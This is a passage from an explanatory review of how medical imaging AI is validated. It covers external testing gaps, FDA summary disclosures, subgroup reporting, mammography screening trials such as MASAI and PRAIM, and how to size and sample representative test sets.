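- *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026) found it in 2 of 61.

These reviews cover different tasks and used different selection rules, so their figures don't show whether the practice is spreading. But they do show that in some fields a recent paper will almost certainly report only an internal score.

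Surgical AI, which mostly analyses video of operations, has a similar gap. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) screened the 2023 papers from MICCAI, a leading conference on computing for medical images. Of the 46 that applied deep learning to surgical data, 19.6% tested the model on out-of-distribution data (data unlike the training data, such as from another hospital or type of operation). Another 54.4% did not, and 26.1% left it unclear, so the true share is between about 20% and 46%.

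The test sets were also small, with a median of 22 videos and a minimum of 2. A long video yields thousands of frames, but frames from one operation resemble each other, so counting frames can make a test look much larger than it is. When Reinke and colleagues accounted for this similarity in one common task, the confidence interval became 13 times wider. Only one of the 46 papers accounted for possible shortcuts in its modelling, and three more mentioned them.

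A second screening, of 89 papers from the 2025 conference, gave largely the same results, but the share of papers that left it unclear whether the test set had stayed untouched during development rose from 37% to 74%. The researchers used a simpler procedure the second time, which may explain part of that rise.

### Publication bias

Reviews can count only what researchers publish. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a narrative review, argues that journals and their incentives favour positive results and so inflate expectations of how AI will perform in practice. If teams tend not to publish poor results from external tests, the published falls in performance are smaller than the real ones. A summary of the 2022 review also lists possible publication bias among its limitations.

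Selection can also exaggerate the fall in scores between internal and external tests. If a team trains ten models and reports the one with the best score on its internal test set, that score is probably a little high by luck. The model will then tend to score lower on another hospital's images, even if the two hospitals are identical.

The tongue cancer review shows how much the choice of model can matter. Its main analysis used the best-performing model from each study and found an average sensitivity of 81.5% and specificity of 83.8%. When the researchers used the worst model instead, sensitivity fell 22.6 points to 58.9%, and specificity fell to 74.6%. The worst models don't give a fair estimate either, since nobody would choose to use them, but the gap in sensitivity is larger than most of the drops reported in reviews of external validation.

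These two kinds of selection work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger, so a published average could be too high or too low.

### What an average fall mixes together

Even a complete record of every external test would not show why scores fall. In a hypothetical example, one model loses 0.08 of its AUROC because its shortcut is missing at the new hospital, but gains 0.06 because the cancers there are more advanced. Its score falls by only 0.02, so a review would class it as nearly unchanged. A second model reads signs of disease correctly, but its score falls by 0.08 because the labelling software misreads many of the new hospital's reports. The average fall of 0.05 suggests a moderate problem with both models, although the first has a serious fault and the second may have none.

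The remedy for a drop in performance on external data depends on the cause. A hospital can deal with faulty labels by having doctors check them and can partly correct for a known difference in case mix by reweighting, but a shortcut usually requires a different model or different training data. However, Ridley reports that Yu and colleagues considered the causes of these drops largely unknown.

Some reviews pool different studies, which makes the comparison even harder. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% from 15 studies with internal validation and 83% from 8 studies with external validation. Pooled specificity was 83% in the first group and 85% in the second. The two groups contained different mixes of models and cancers, so the six-point gap in sensitivity does not measure how much any particular model's sensitivity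 fell. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) did not calculate a pooled fall in performance because its studies used different outcomes and measures.

### What the FDA's summaries disclose

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices that companies may sell in the United States. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), it had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Mesko (2026) also puts the total at over 1,600 in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive.

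Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 authorisations in 2024, 159 of them by this route. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each decision.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries of all 691 devices on the FDA's list up to July 2023. The table shows how many summaries contained each detail.

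| Detail in the summary | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Whether researchers collected the data before or after planning the study | 305 | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Results for separate groups, such as men and women | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 31 | 4.5% |

A hospital needs to know at least the test sites and the test patients' demographic make-up to compare those patients with its own, but each is missing from more than four in five summaries. Among the summaries that reported numbers, the medians were 4 sites and 300 patients.

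Sample size is hard to interpret without the study design. Suppose a device finds 90% of the diseased patients in a test set of 300. If half the patients are ill, the margin of error on that sensitivity is about 5 points. If the set is a consecutive cohort in which 5% are ill, it has only 15 cases and the margin is about 15 points. The first set gives a more precise estimate but is more likely to contain a disproportionate number of obvious cases. Almost half the summaries don't give the design. Of the 368 that do, 63 report a case-control study, the design that overstated accuracy most in earlier research on diagnostic tests.

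The count makes the gaps look somewhat worse than they are. It includes scanners and software that measures brain structures, for which sensitivity to a disease may not be a meaningful figure, so the share of purely diagnostic devices that report sensitivity is probably above 24%. Companies have also reported results for separate groups more often over time, for 2.5% of the devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared since. The FDA's list has more than doubled in length since the study's cut-off, so the current share could be higher.

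Other reviews also found limited testing behind these devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) reviewed the radiology devices on the list. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, it found that companies had clinically tested 208 of the 717 devices with available documents (29%) and had tested 33 (5%) prospectively, on data collected for the test. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices in all specialties, in which 24% had no clinical performance study and 8% of the studies were prospective.

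### Results for groups of patients

Published studies give more detail than the FDA's summaries, but they seldom break down the results by demographic group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies of 252 radiology products on sale in the United States or Europe. Researchers gave the number of patients in each group by sex, age, or race and ethnicity in 392 of the studies. They also reported how well the product performed in those groups in only 77. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include these results, and neither were studies paid for by the manufacturer.

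The evidence is also concentrated on a few products. Nine had ten or more studies, and 135 had only one. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which reads chest X-rays, had 34 studies, and 16 of them gave results for at least one demographic group.

Walston and colleagues use a formula to show how much an overall score can hide. If a product's overall sensitivity is S and a group makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is:

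lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S) / x

In the studies of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, average sensitivity was 84% and 47% of patients were women. The formula gives a lowest possible sensitivity for women of 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero whenever overall sensitivity is 86% or less.

These figures are limits, not estimates. The 66% figure for women would require the product to find every diseased man, which is very unlikely. For sensitivity, x should be the group's share of diseased patients, which can differ from its share of everyone tested. The formula is still useful because it shows that a product with a good average can perform badly on a small group.

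Reporting a breakdown by patient group helps only if each group is large enough. Walston and colleagues calculated that measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 diseased patients per group. At a tuberculosis prevalence of 10%, a test set would need nearly 1,400 men and 1,400 women. They judged that 14 of 21 datasets for tuberculosis products may be too small to compare the sexes.

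A representative test set also depends on more than sex, age and ethnicity. In the Swedish mammography experiment, the largest errors came from the make of scanner, which this review did not count. A study could report all three demographic breakdowns and still use images from only one manufacturer's scanners.

### Registered trials of authorised devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, and published papers for trials linked to every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 devices (2.5%) and results in peer-reviewed journals for 12. Only 3 devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, 3 had a registered trial.

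The title overstates what the method can show, because the researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summary pages and could have missed trials that companies or hospitals ran after clearance. The 545 published studies in Walston and colleagues' review also show that radiology products have more evidence than "3 of 1,059" suggests, although most of it concerns accuracy.

The two counts measure different things. A trial of patient outcomes tests whether using a device makes people healthier, while a representative accuracy study tests whether the device's answers are right for the patients it will serve. A device could do well in a representative accuracy study without ever entering an outcomes trial. The 34 registered trials also provide little evidence on representativeness. Of these, 28 used accuracy or another substitute for patient benefit as the main outcome, 23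 took place entirely in the United States, and only 9 reported results for any subgroup.

### What a missing figure means

When a public summary leaves out details about the test set, outsiders cannot judge whether the set was representative. The omission does not prove that the set was unrepresentative, because the FDA may have seen data that the company did not publish. The agency says its review includes "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity" for the device's intended use, according to a statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing public evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, but they object that doctors and hospitals cannot check for themselves.

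Even a complete summary can describe a poor test. A company could list four hospitals, 300 patients and a balanced mix of ages, and still have chosen only clear-cut cases.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a finding that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This is a reason for caution, but recalls are a poor measure of how well a model reads images. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices and attributed 75% of them to software problems, such as lost scans and wrong doses. Their example faults for the 40 devices include flipped images, grease that caused marks on head scans and a weak battery, and only one example mentions low sensitivity. A model that misses more cancers at a clinic than its test set suggested may never be recalled, because the clinic would notice only if it followed up the patients the model did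 not flag.

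## Tests on consecutive patients and in routine care

Breast screening programmes are a good place to test AI on a consecutive cohort, meaning everyone who used a service in a given period. Researchers can find out which cancers a model missed, because the programmes invite the same women every two or three years and cancer registries record the diagnoses in between. A consecutive cohort has the service's own prevalence, case mix and scanners, and includes the poor images, implants and harmless abnormalities that curated test sets tend to leave out.

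The choice of patients affects how AI compares with radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI clearly beat radiologists in laboratory reading studies of mammograms, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81. On consecutive screening cohorts, AI performed about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the exams. One likely reason is that radiologists read less accurately in a laboratory, as the Swedish rereading experiment suggested.

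Some products do well on consecutive patients. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (2019) tested software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. The software had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% on more than 100,000 consecutive visits.

### The UK pilot

In the British programme, two readers examine each mammogram, and disagreements usually go to a further review called arbitration. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, tested a commercial product as a replacement for one of the readers. They did not name the product or publish its accuracy, so the study is useful for its method.

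The researchers selected 26,000 women to represent everyone who attended two centres, in Guildford and south-west London, in 2013–2015. They left out women whose images the vendor had already received. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 526 of the women (2.0%) within 39 months: 253 at the screening itself, 84 between screening rounds (interval cancers) and 189 at the next round.

The researchers built an enriched set of 2,052 screening episodes from 1,589 other women, all with cancer, to measure sensitivity separately for each type and grade of cancer. They kept it separate from the representative set, which they used to compare the product's sensitivity and specificity with the radiologists'.

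The representative set matched its two centres but not the national programme. Hologic machines scanned 24,208 of the women (93%), GE machines 957 and Siemens machines 835. In the five British services that Kelly and colleagues later studied, 71% of scans came from Hologic machines, 22% from Siemens and 7% from GE, and one service used only Siemens. A product could fail on every Siemens image in the pilot with little effect on its overall score. Matching the mix of manufacturers may not be enough, since Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

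The pilot also showed why a test should include images that the product cannot read. The product accepted only exams with exactly four images, and its instructions excluded women with implants or previous breast surgery. Cushnan and colleagues advise against removing these women from the test set, because a clinic still has to screen them and will need human readers for their exams. They also recommend reporting how many exams a product rejects and checking that its warning messages are clear.

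The researchers tested two thresholds. They set one to match the average second reader's specificity, because the radiologists advising the study thought the programme could not cope with more recalls. The other was the threshold the vendor recommended for clinical use, at which the product had significantly higher sensitivity and lower specificity.

At the matched threshold, the product recalled as many women as the second readers did, but not the same women. It missed some cancers that radiologists had found and flagged others that they had missed, so it disagreed with the first reader more often than the second reader did. These disagreements increase the number of cases that need arbitration. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI, total reading time fell by 32%, but the number of arbitration reads rose by 60%.

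The vendor declined to provide a continuous score or the location of each suspicious area. Without the locations, the researchers could not check whether the AI had flagged the cancer or something else in the image.

### The Danish evaluation and verification bias

Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) studied a whole screening population in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. The Region of Southern Denmark carried out 272,008 screenings between August 2014 and August 2018. The researchers excluded 8.3% of them for reasons such as missing images or follow-up, which left 249,402 screenings and 2,033 cancers diagnosed within two years.

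They ran Lunit INSIGHT MMG on these exams and compared it with the first radiologist to read each one. The table shows sensitivity with the AI's threshold set to match the first readers' specificity of 97.7%.

| Cancers counted | First readers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers within two years (2,033) | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Found at the screening (1,475) | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Interval cancers (558) | 7.0% | 21.0% |
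| Also including cancers found at the next round or up to seven years later | 31.5% | 35.1% |

The nearly equal results in the first row come from two different sets of cancers. The comparison is also subject to verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the tests that settle the diagnosis. As in other studies of past exams, nobody investigated the women whom only the AI had flagged.

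The effect can be large. Suppose 100 women have a cancer, and the radiologists and the AI each flag 70 of them, including 50 in common. The 70 flagged by the radiologists are diagnosed, and follow-up finds cancer in 8 of the 20 flagged only by the AI and 4 of the 10 flagged by neither. The study therefore counts 82 cancers and reports a sensitivity of 70/82, or 85%, for the radiologists and 58/82, or 71%, for the AI, although the true figure for both is 70%.

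Longer follow-up reduces this bias. When Kühl and colleagues included cancers found later, the share of the AI's flags that counted as correct rose from 18.4% to 22.6%, while the first readers' share rose only from 18.7% to 20.2%.

An AI can also get credit for flagging a woman with cancer when it marked the wrong spot. In the British study, Google's AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases, but the precise lesion in only 58.1%.

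Two other features of the Danish study limit what a hospital can conclude from it. All the images came from Siemens machines, and the researchers set the threshold on the same exams they used to measure accuracy. Because that threshold was suited to the study's patients, the comparison doesn't show how well the AI would do with one chosen beforehand.

### A screening product in a clinic for symptoms

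Women who go to a clinic with a lump or breast pain have more cancers and more harmless abnormalities, such as cysts, than women invited for screening. Ngo, Niller and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography*, ran a later version of the Lunit product on images from such a clinic in Freiburg, Germany. The AUROC was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.00).

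At its preset threshold of 10 out of 100, the AI product detected 14 of 15 cancers but also flagged 30 of the 141 breasts without cancer. Two radiologists reading together detected 13 cancers and flagged one breast without cancer. Of the AI's 30 false alarms, 26 were in dense breasts. It flagged 37% of the dense breasts without cancer.

Yet the AUROC in dense breasts was 0.99, meaning the AI ranked cancers above nearly all healthy breasts, so the problem was mainly the threshold. In the Danish study, the AI matched the first readers' specificity at a threshold of about 81, but the two studies used different versions of the AI, and the Danish one scored whole exams instead of single breasts.

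Ngo and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They started with 2,118 women and kept 78, after excluding 1,517 because follow-up images or tissue reports were unavailable. The researchers set out to include everyone, but women with complete records may differ from those excluded, so the final group may not represent the clinic's patients. The images date from 2013, only 14 women had cancer, and at least one author is affiliated with Lunit.

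### Several products on the same patients

A hospital choosing between products needs them tested on the same patients, because scores from separate studies reflect differences between patients as well as between products. Grzybowski and Brona (2021), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms*, counted only two earlier direct comparisons of retinopathy products. Their study compared two products on images from a local screening programme, but they describe the sample as non-representative, so the results could not show how often either product would be right in that programme.

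Later comparisons came closer to ordinary practice. Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, recruited 156 patients attending screening and follow-up and photographed their eyes with a handheld camera. A study of that size can compare many algorithms but cannot rank them reliably. If 21 algorithms, all with a true sensitivity of 90%, were each tested on a different group of 50 diseased patients, chance alone would typically spread their measured sensitivities from about 81% to 97%. Testing them all on the same patients would narrow that spread, but the top score would still partly reflect chance.

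*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* by Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) compared IDx-DR, which sorts patients into categories, with RetCAD, which returns a number. Both analyzed images taken without widening the pupils. The researchers identify missing and low-quality images as one of the main problems in routine use. A clinic can adapt a product that returns a number by moving the threshold, but has fewer ways to adapt one that returns only a category.

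*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compared two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays from 1,680 patients at one hospital. Vendor A's product had higher sensitivity for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while vendor B's had higher specificity for the same findings. This does not show that either product is better overall, because different thresholds could produce the same pattern even if both ranked the images equally well.

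The reference standard in that study was a CT scan taken within 14 days, or within 2 days for fast-changing conditions. This is much stronger than a radiologist's report on the X-ray, but it restricts the test to patients whose doctors ordered a CT. The researchers also counted only the 1,981 of 3,573 abnormalities (55.4%) that radiologists could see on the X-ray after checking the CT, so a product that found all of them would still miss 45% of the abnormalities on the CT scans.

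The performance gap between products can also depend on the scanner. In the VAI.B experiment, the same change of scanner affected one product far more than another.

### What the MASAI trial found

A prospective trial avoids much of the verification problem, because radiologists see the AI's output when they read an exam and can recall a woman it flagged for further tests. In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

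Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with the counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
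| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which does not depend on whether anyone confirmed a particular AI flag. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook cancers, more would have been diagnosed later. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse. The result did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's summary suggests that it does.

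The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78%. Some of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) considers real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help to settle this, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

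AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%. According to ecancer, the researchers acknowledge that the trial was limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography device and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and that it did not record ethnicity.

### Other prospective studies

The German PRAIM study covered a wider range of equipment. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites that used scanners from five manufacturers. Radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

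PRAIM was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI. Exams that the AI considered normal made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the other group, so the AI group contained easier exams and probably fewer cancers. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group. Correcting for this imbalance more than doubled the difference, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model, although the researchers got similar results with several other adjustment methods. The researchers' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software.

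PRAIM's most direct evidence comes from a feature that warned radiologists when they had judged an exam normal but the AI found it suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. A study of old images would have left it unclear whether many of these patients had cancer. PRAIM's main results do not include interval cancers, so they cannot show how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

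In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that exams above a preset score went to joint review even if neither radiologist had flagged them. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. The ratio was 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), which is good evidence that the combination finds at least as many cancers but only weak evidence that it finds more.

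### Did the retrospective estimates hold up?

Studies of past images suggested that AI would catch cancers that radiologists miss, and the prospective studies support this. The expected size of the effect on interval cancers is harder to check. The AI flagged 21% of interval cancers in the Danish data, so acting correctly on every flag could have prevented at most about a fifth of them. The 12% reduction in MASAI is within that limit, but its confidence interval includes no reduction, and the two studies used different products.

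The trials do not show that AI could read mammograms alone. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven retrospective studies with 447,676 exams. Five tested versions 1.4 to 1.7 of Transpara, the product used in MASAI. At a threshold of 9 out of 10, Transpara wrongly flagged 10.8% of exams and missed a cancer in 0.12%. In MASAI, only 1.5% of women in the AI group had a false positive result, because radiologists made the final decision.

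The estimate of missed cancers also depends on the follow-up. Two studies in the review counted only cancers found at screening, which makes the AI appear to miss fewer. Zeng and colleagues attribute the variation in results at the same threshold to such differences and to software changes.

### When the software changes

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening exams. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the highest score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although 23 of these cancers moved up to that score and 24 moved down from it.

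The newer version also gave the highest score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 25.2% for the older version. It therefore agreed with the radiologists more often, whether they were right or wrong. Cancers found at screening are by definition ones that radiologists caught, so a version that agrees more with radiologists will score better on past data even if it finds no more of the cancers they miss.

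Version 2.1 became available in December 2024. MASAI finished enrolling women in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026, so it tested an older version than the one clinics could already buy by then. Cushnan and colleagues consider it impractical to run a new trial for every vendor and version. In Britain, women attend screening every three years, so each trial would need at least three years to collect the interval cancers. Cushnan and colleagues suggest testing new versions on stored representative data first, then running simulated trials in which radiologists respond to the AI's output.

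### Checks after installation

Hospitals can also keep testing a product once it is in use. At the two London services, Kelly and colleagues used the AI's recall rate as an early warning because it is available long before the cancer diagnoses. They aimed to keep it within two percentage points of the first readers' rate. After the threshold was reset, the AI's rate met this target at one service (6.7% against 4.7%) but not at the other (10% against 4.7%).

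A recall rate cannot show whether the AI is flagging the right women. The 9,266 exams in that study included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes a gradual change hard to notice.

A hospital can instead test a product on images altered to resemble its own scanning methods. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Soliman (2026) used this approach to test a publicly available model that searches CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The 21 test scans contained 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. Soliman added noise to imitate lower radiation doses and averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones.

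| Scan | Nodules found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 45.2% |
| Two simulated lower doses | 52 and 53 | 41.3% and 42.1% |
| Simulated 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| Simulated 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The drop at 5 mm appeared at every threshold Soliman tried, so a hospital that uses thick slices has good reason to test this model further before relying on it. The small drops in the other rows amount to four or five nodules and could be due to chance.

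The original sensitivity of 45.2% is less informative. Soliman treats the scans as external data, but they come from LIDC-IDRI, which also supplied the scans in LUNA16, the model's training benchmark. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the test scans. Such a low score on scans from the same collection may also reflect a problem in how they were prepared for the model. The method requires no special equipment, but it tests only the changes someone thinks to simulate, and simulated noise does not fully reproduce a real low-dose scan.

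### Small groups and other settings

Even a large consecutive cohort contains few patients with rare conditions. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* (2023), only 2.0% of the chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the researchers judged their accuracy figures for that condition unreliable. Kelly and colleagues' cohort of 115,973 women included only 21 cancers among those of mixed ethnicity.

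Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing a group properly takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 exams. The second figure seems too low, because screening found 876 cancers in their whole cohort, or 7.6 per 1,000 women. At that rate, 150 to 200 cancers would require roughly 20,000 to 26,000 exams from that group. For small groups, an enriched set like the one in the UK pilot is more realistic.

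*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (2026) describes a chest X-ray product built for adults that had an AUROC of at least 0.973 for every condition tested in children. But in children aged two or under, it found only half of the collapsed lungs, and lowering the threshold raised this to 60%.

Good results in mammography do not guarantee good results on other kinds of breast image. Hall (2026) reports in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI* that an MRI model trained on 12,241 exams had an AUROC of 0.767 on external data, compared with 0.913 for radiologists. Its specificity was 54.7%, compared with their 77.4%. The test included only 158 women, 21 of them with cancer, but the gap in AUROC is wide. In mammography, most of the trial evidence concerns one product at a time. Britain's planned EDITH trial should broaden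 that evidence. It will compare different AI products across 30 sites, according to HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*.

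## What a representative validation requires

The screening cohorts come closer to ordinary practice than any curated test set, but better planning could have prevented some of their weaknesses. The Danish researchers, for example, set the AI's threshold on the same exams they used to evaluate it, and few women in the UK pilot were scanned on Siemens machines. Developers and hospitals can avoid such problems by planning a test in a fixed order, because each decision depends on the one before it.

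### Name the patients and the use

A usable definition of the target population covers who the patients are, what their doctors already know, which machines and views the hospital uses, and what happens when the model flags an image. "Adults with a possible pneumothorax" is too vague. A more specific population would be adults who come to the emergency department with chest pain or breathlessness and are X-rayed before any treatment for pneumothorax, with flagged images moved to the top of the radiologist's queue. Almost none of these patients would have a chest drain, so testing on them would expose a model that only detects drains.

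Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) say in *The Challenge Dataset* that this step is often overlooked. They tested an AI product for a group of Canadian hospitals that wanted to prioritise the chest X-rays of outpatients, inpatients and emergency patients. The product analysed only X-rays taken from back to front. Hospitals often take them from front to back when patients are too ill to stand, so the product probably covered fewer patients than the hospitals intended.

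The supplier's definition of the intended use population may also differ from the hospital's. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) defines this population as the people for whom the supplier says the technology can be used. A hospital should start from its own patients and note any whom the supplier excludes, because someone still has to read their scans.

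### List what changes performance

A test set has to match the factors that affect an imaging model's performance. These usually include the stage and type of disease, look-alike conditions, age, the scanner's make and software, the reason for the scan and any treatment visible in the image. Audits of the training data can suggest others.

Earlier results can show which factors are most important to match. The product in the Swiss mammography study detected 65.7% of cancers on Philips images and 90.5% on those from GE and Siemens. If 10% of the cancers in a test set came from Philips scanners, compared with 50% at a clinic, the test would overstate the product's sensitivity at that clinic by about 10 points. As in the earlier case-mix example, this error is the difference in the share of cancers (40 points) multiplied by the difference in sensitivity (24.8 points). For this product, a developer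 should match the scanners before any factor that changes sensitivity by only a point or two.

### Sample consecutively or with known fractions

The simplest way to match all these factors, even those nobody thought to list, is to include every patient from a given period. The period should be recent because scanners and software change. Researchers also need to account for everyone they exclude, since a plan to include everyone can still produce a selected group. The German clinic study started with 2,118 women and kept 78.

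If the disease is rare, researchers can include all the diseased patients and a random sample of the healthy ones, then use the known sampling fraction to weight the results, as in the VAI.B study. Researchers who pick convenient cases from a teaching archive cannot calculate such weights, because they do not know how many similar patients they passed over. Reweighting the cases to match the recorded features of the clinic's patients can help, but only under the assumptions described earlier.

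### Fix the reference standard and threshold first

Researchers should choose the reference standard, including the length of follow-up, before they see any results. In the Swedish data, extending follow-up from 12 to 36 months removed the radiologists' clear advantage over the AI, so a team that chose the period afterwards could pick the one that gave the result it wanted. The people who decide whether a patient has the disease should not see the AI's output, because seeing a flag may make them more inclined to agree with it.

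A clinic should also set the threshold on one group of patients and measure performance on another. Setting a threshold for a chosen false positive rate takes few resources because it needs mainly healthy people. With 2,000 healthy women and a false positive rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point. However, sensitivity at that threshold may still be too low, and measuring it requires people with the disease.

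### How many patients the test needs

The number of diseased patients needed to estimate sensitivity is approximately:

number of diseased patients = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

The number of cancers needed to estimate sensitivity is 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d², where S is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 196 cancers. If 0.8% of women screened have cancer, a consecutive cohort needs about 24,500 exams to include that many. Such a cohort would give a far more precise estimate of specificity than of sensitivity, because nearly all the women in it do not have cancer.

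The reference standard affects both how many cancers a validation needs and how many exams it takes to find them. In Britain, Google's AI had a sensitivity of about 54% over 39 months of follow-up. Measuring that sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 382 cancers. Longer follow-up also finds more cancers, and 2.0% of the women in the UK pilot had one within 39 months. At that rate, about 19,100 exams would be enough.

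Showing that a product exceeds a minimum standard takes more patients than estimating its sensitivity. Sanayei and colleagues calculate that a study needs 398 diseased patients to have an 80% chance of showing that a product with an expected sensitivity of 85% has a sensitivity above 80%. At 0.8% prevalence, that means almost 50,000 exams. With 196 cancers, the same product would pass the test only slightly more than half the time.

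Sensitivity is harder to measure in small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the 24,500 women has 1,225 exams and about 10 cancers, which gives a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Finding 196 cancers in that group would take about 490,000 exams from the whole population.

A separate enriched sample solves this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screening programme's archive holds 25,000 exams from the group over five years, 200 of them with cancer. The researchers take all 200 and a random 2,000 of the 24,800 healthy exams, so each sampled healthy exam counts as 12.4. The AI flags 140 of the cancers and 100 of the healthy exams. Its sensitivity in the group is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. After weighting, the 100 false alarms count as 1,240, so about 10% of the AI's flags are correct. Without the weights, that share would be 58%.

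The researchers also have to weight the small group by its share of cancers in the programme when they calculate overall sensitivity. Suppose the AI finds 140 of 200 cancers (70%) in that group and 160 of 186 (86%) among the other women. Pooling the two samples gives 300 of 386, or 78%. If the group accounts for 5% of cancers in the programme, the correct overall sensitivity is 85%. That figure alone would not show the AI's weakness in the small group. A drawback of using five years of archived exams is that older images may come from scanners the programme has since replaced.

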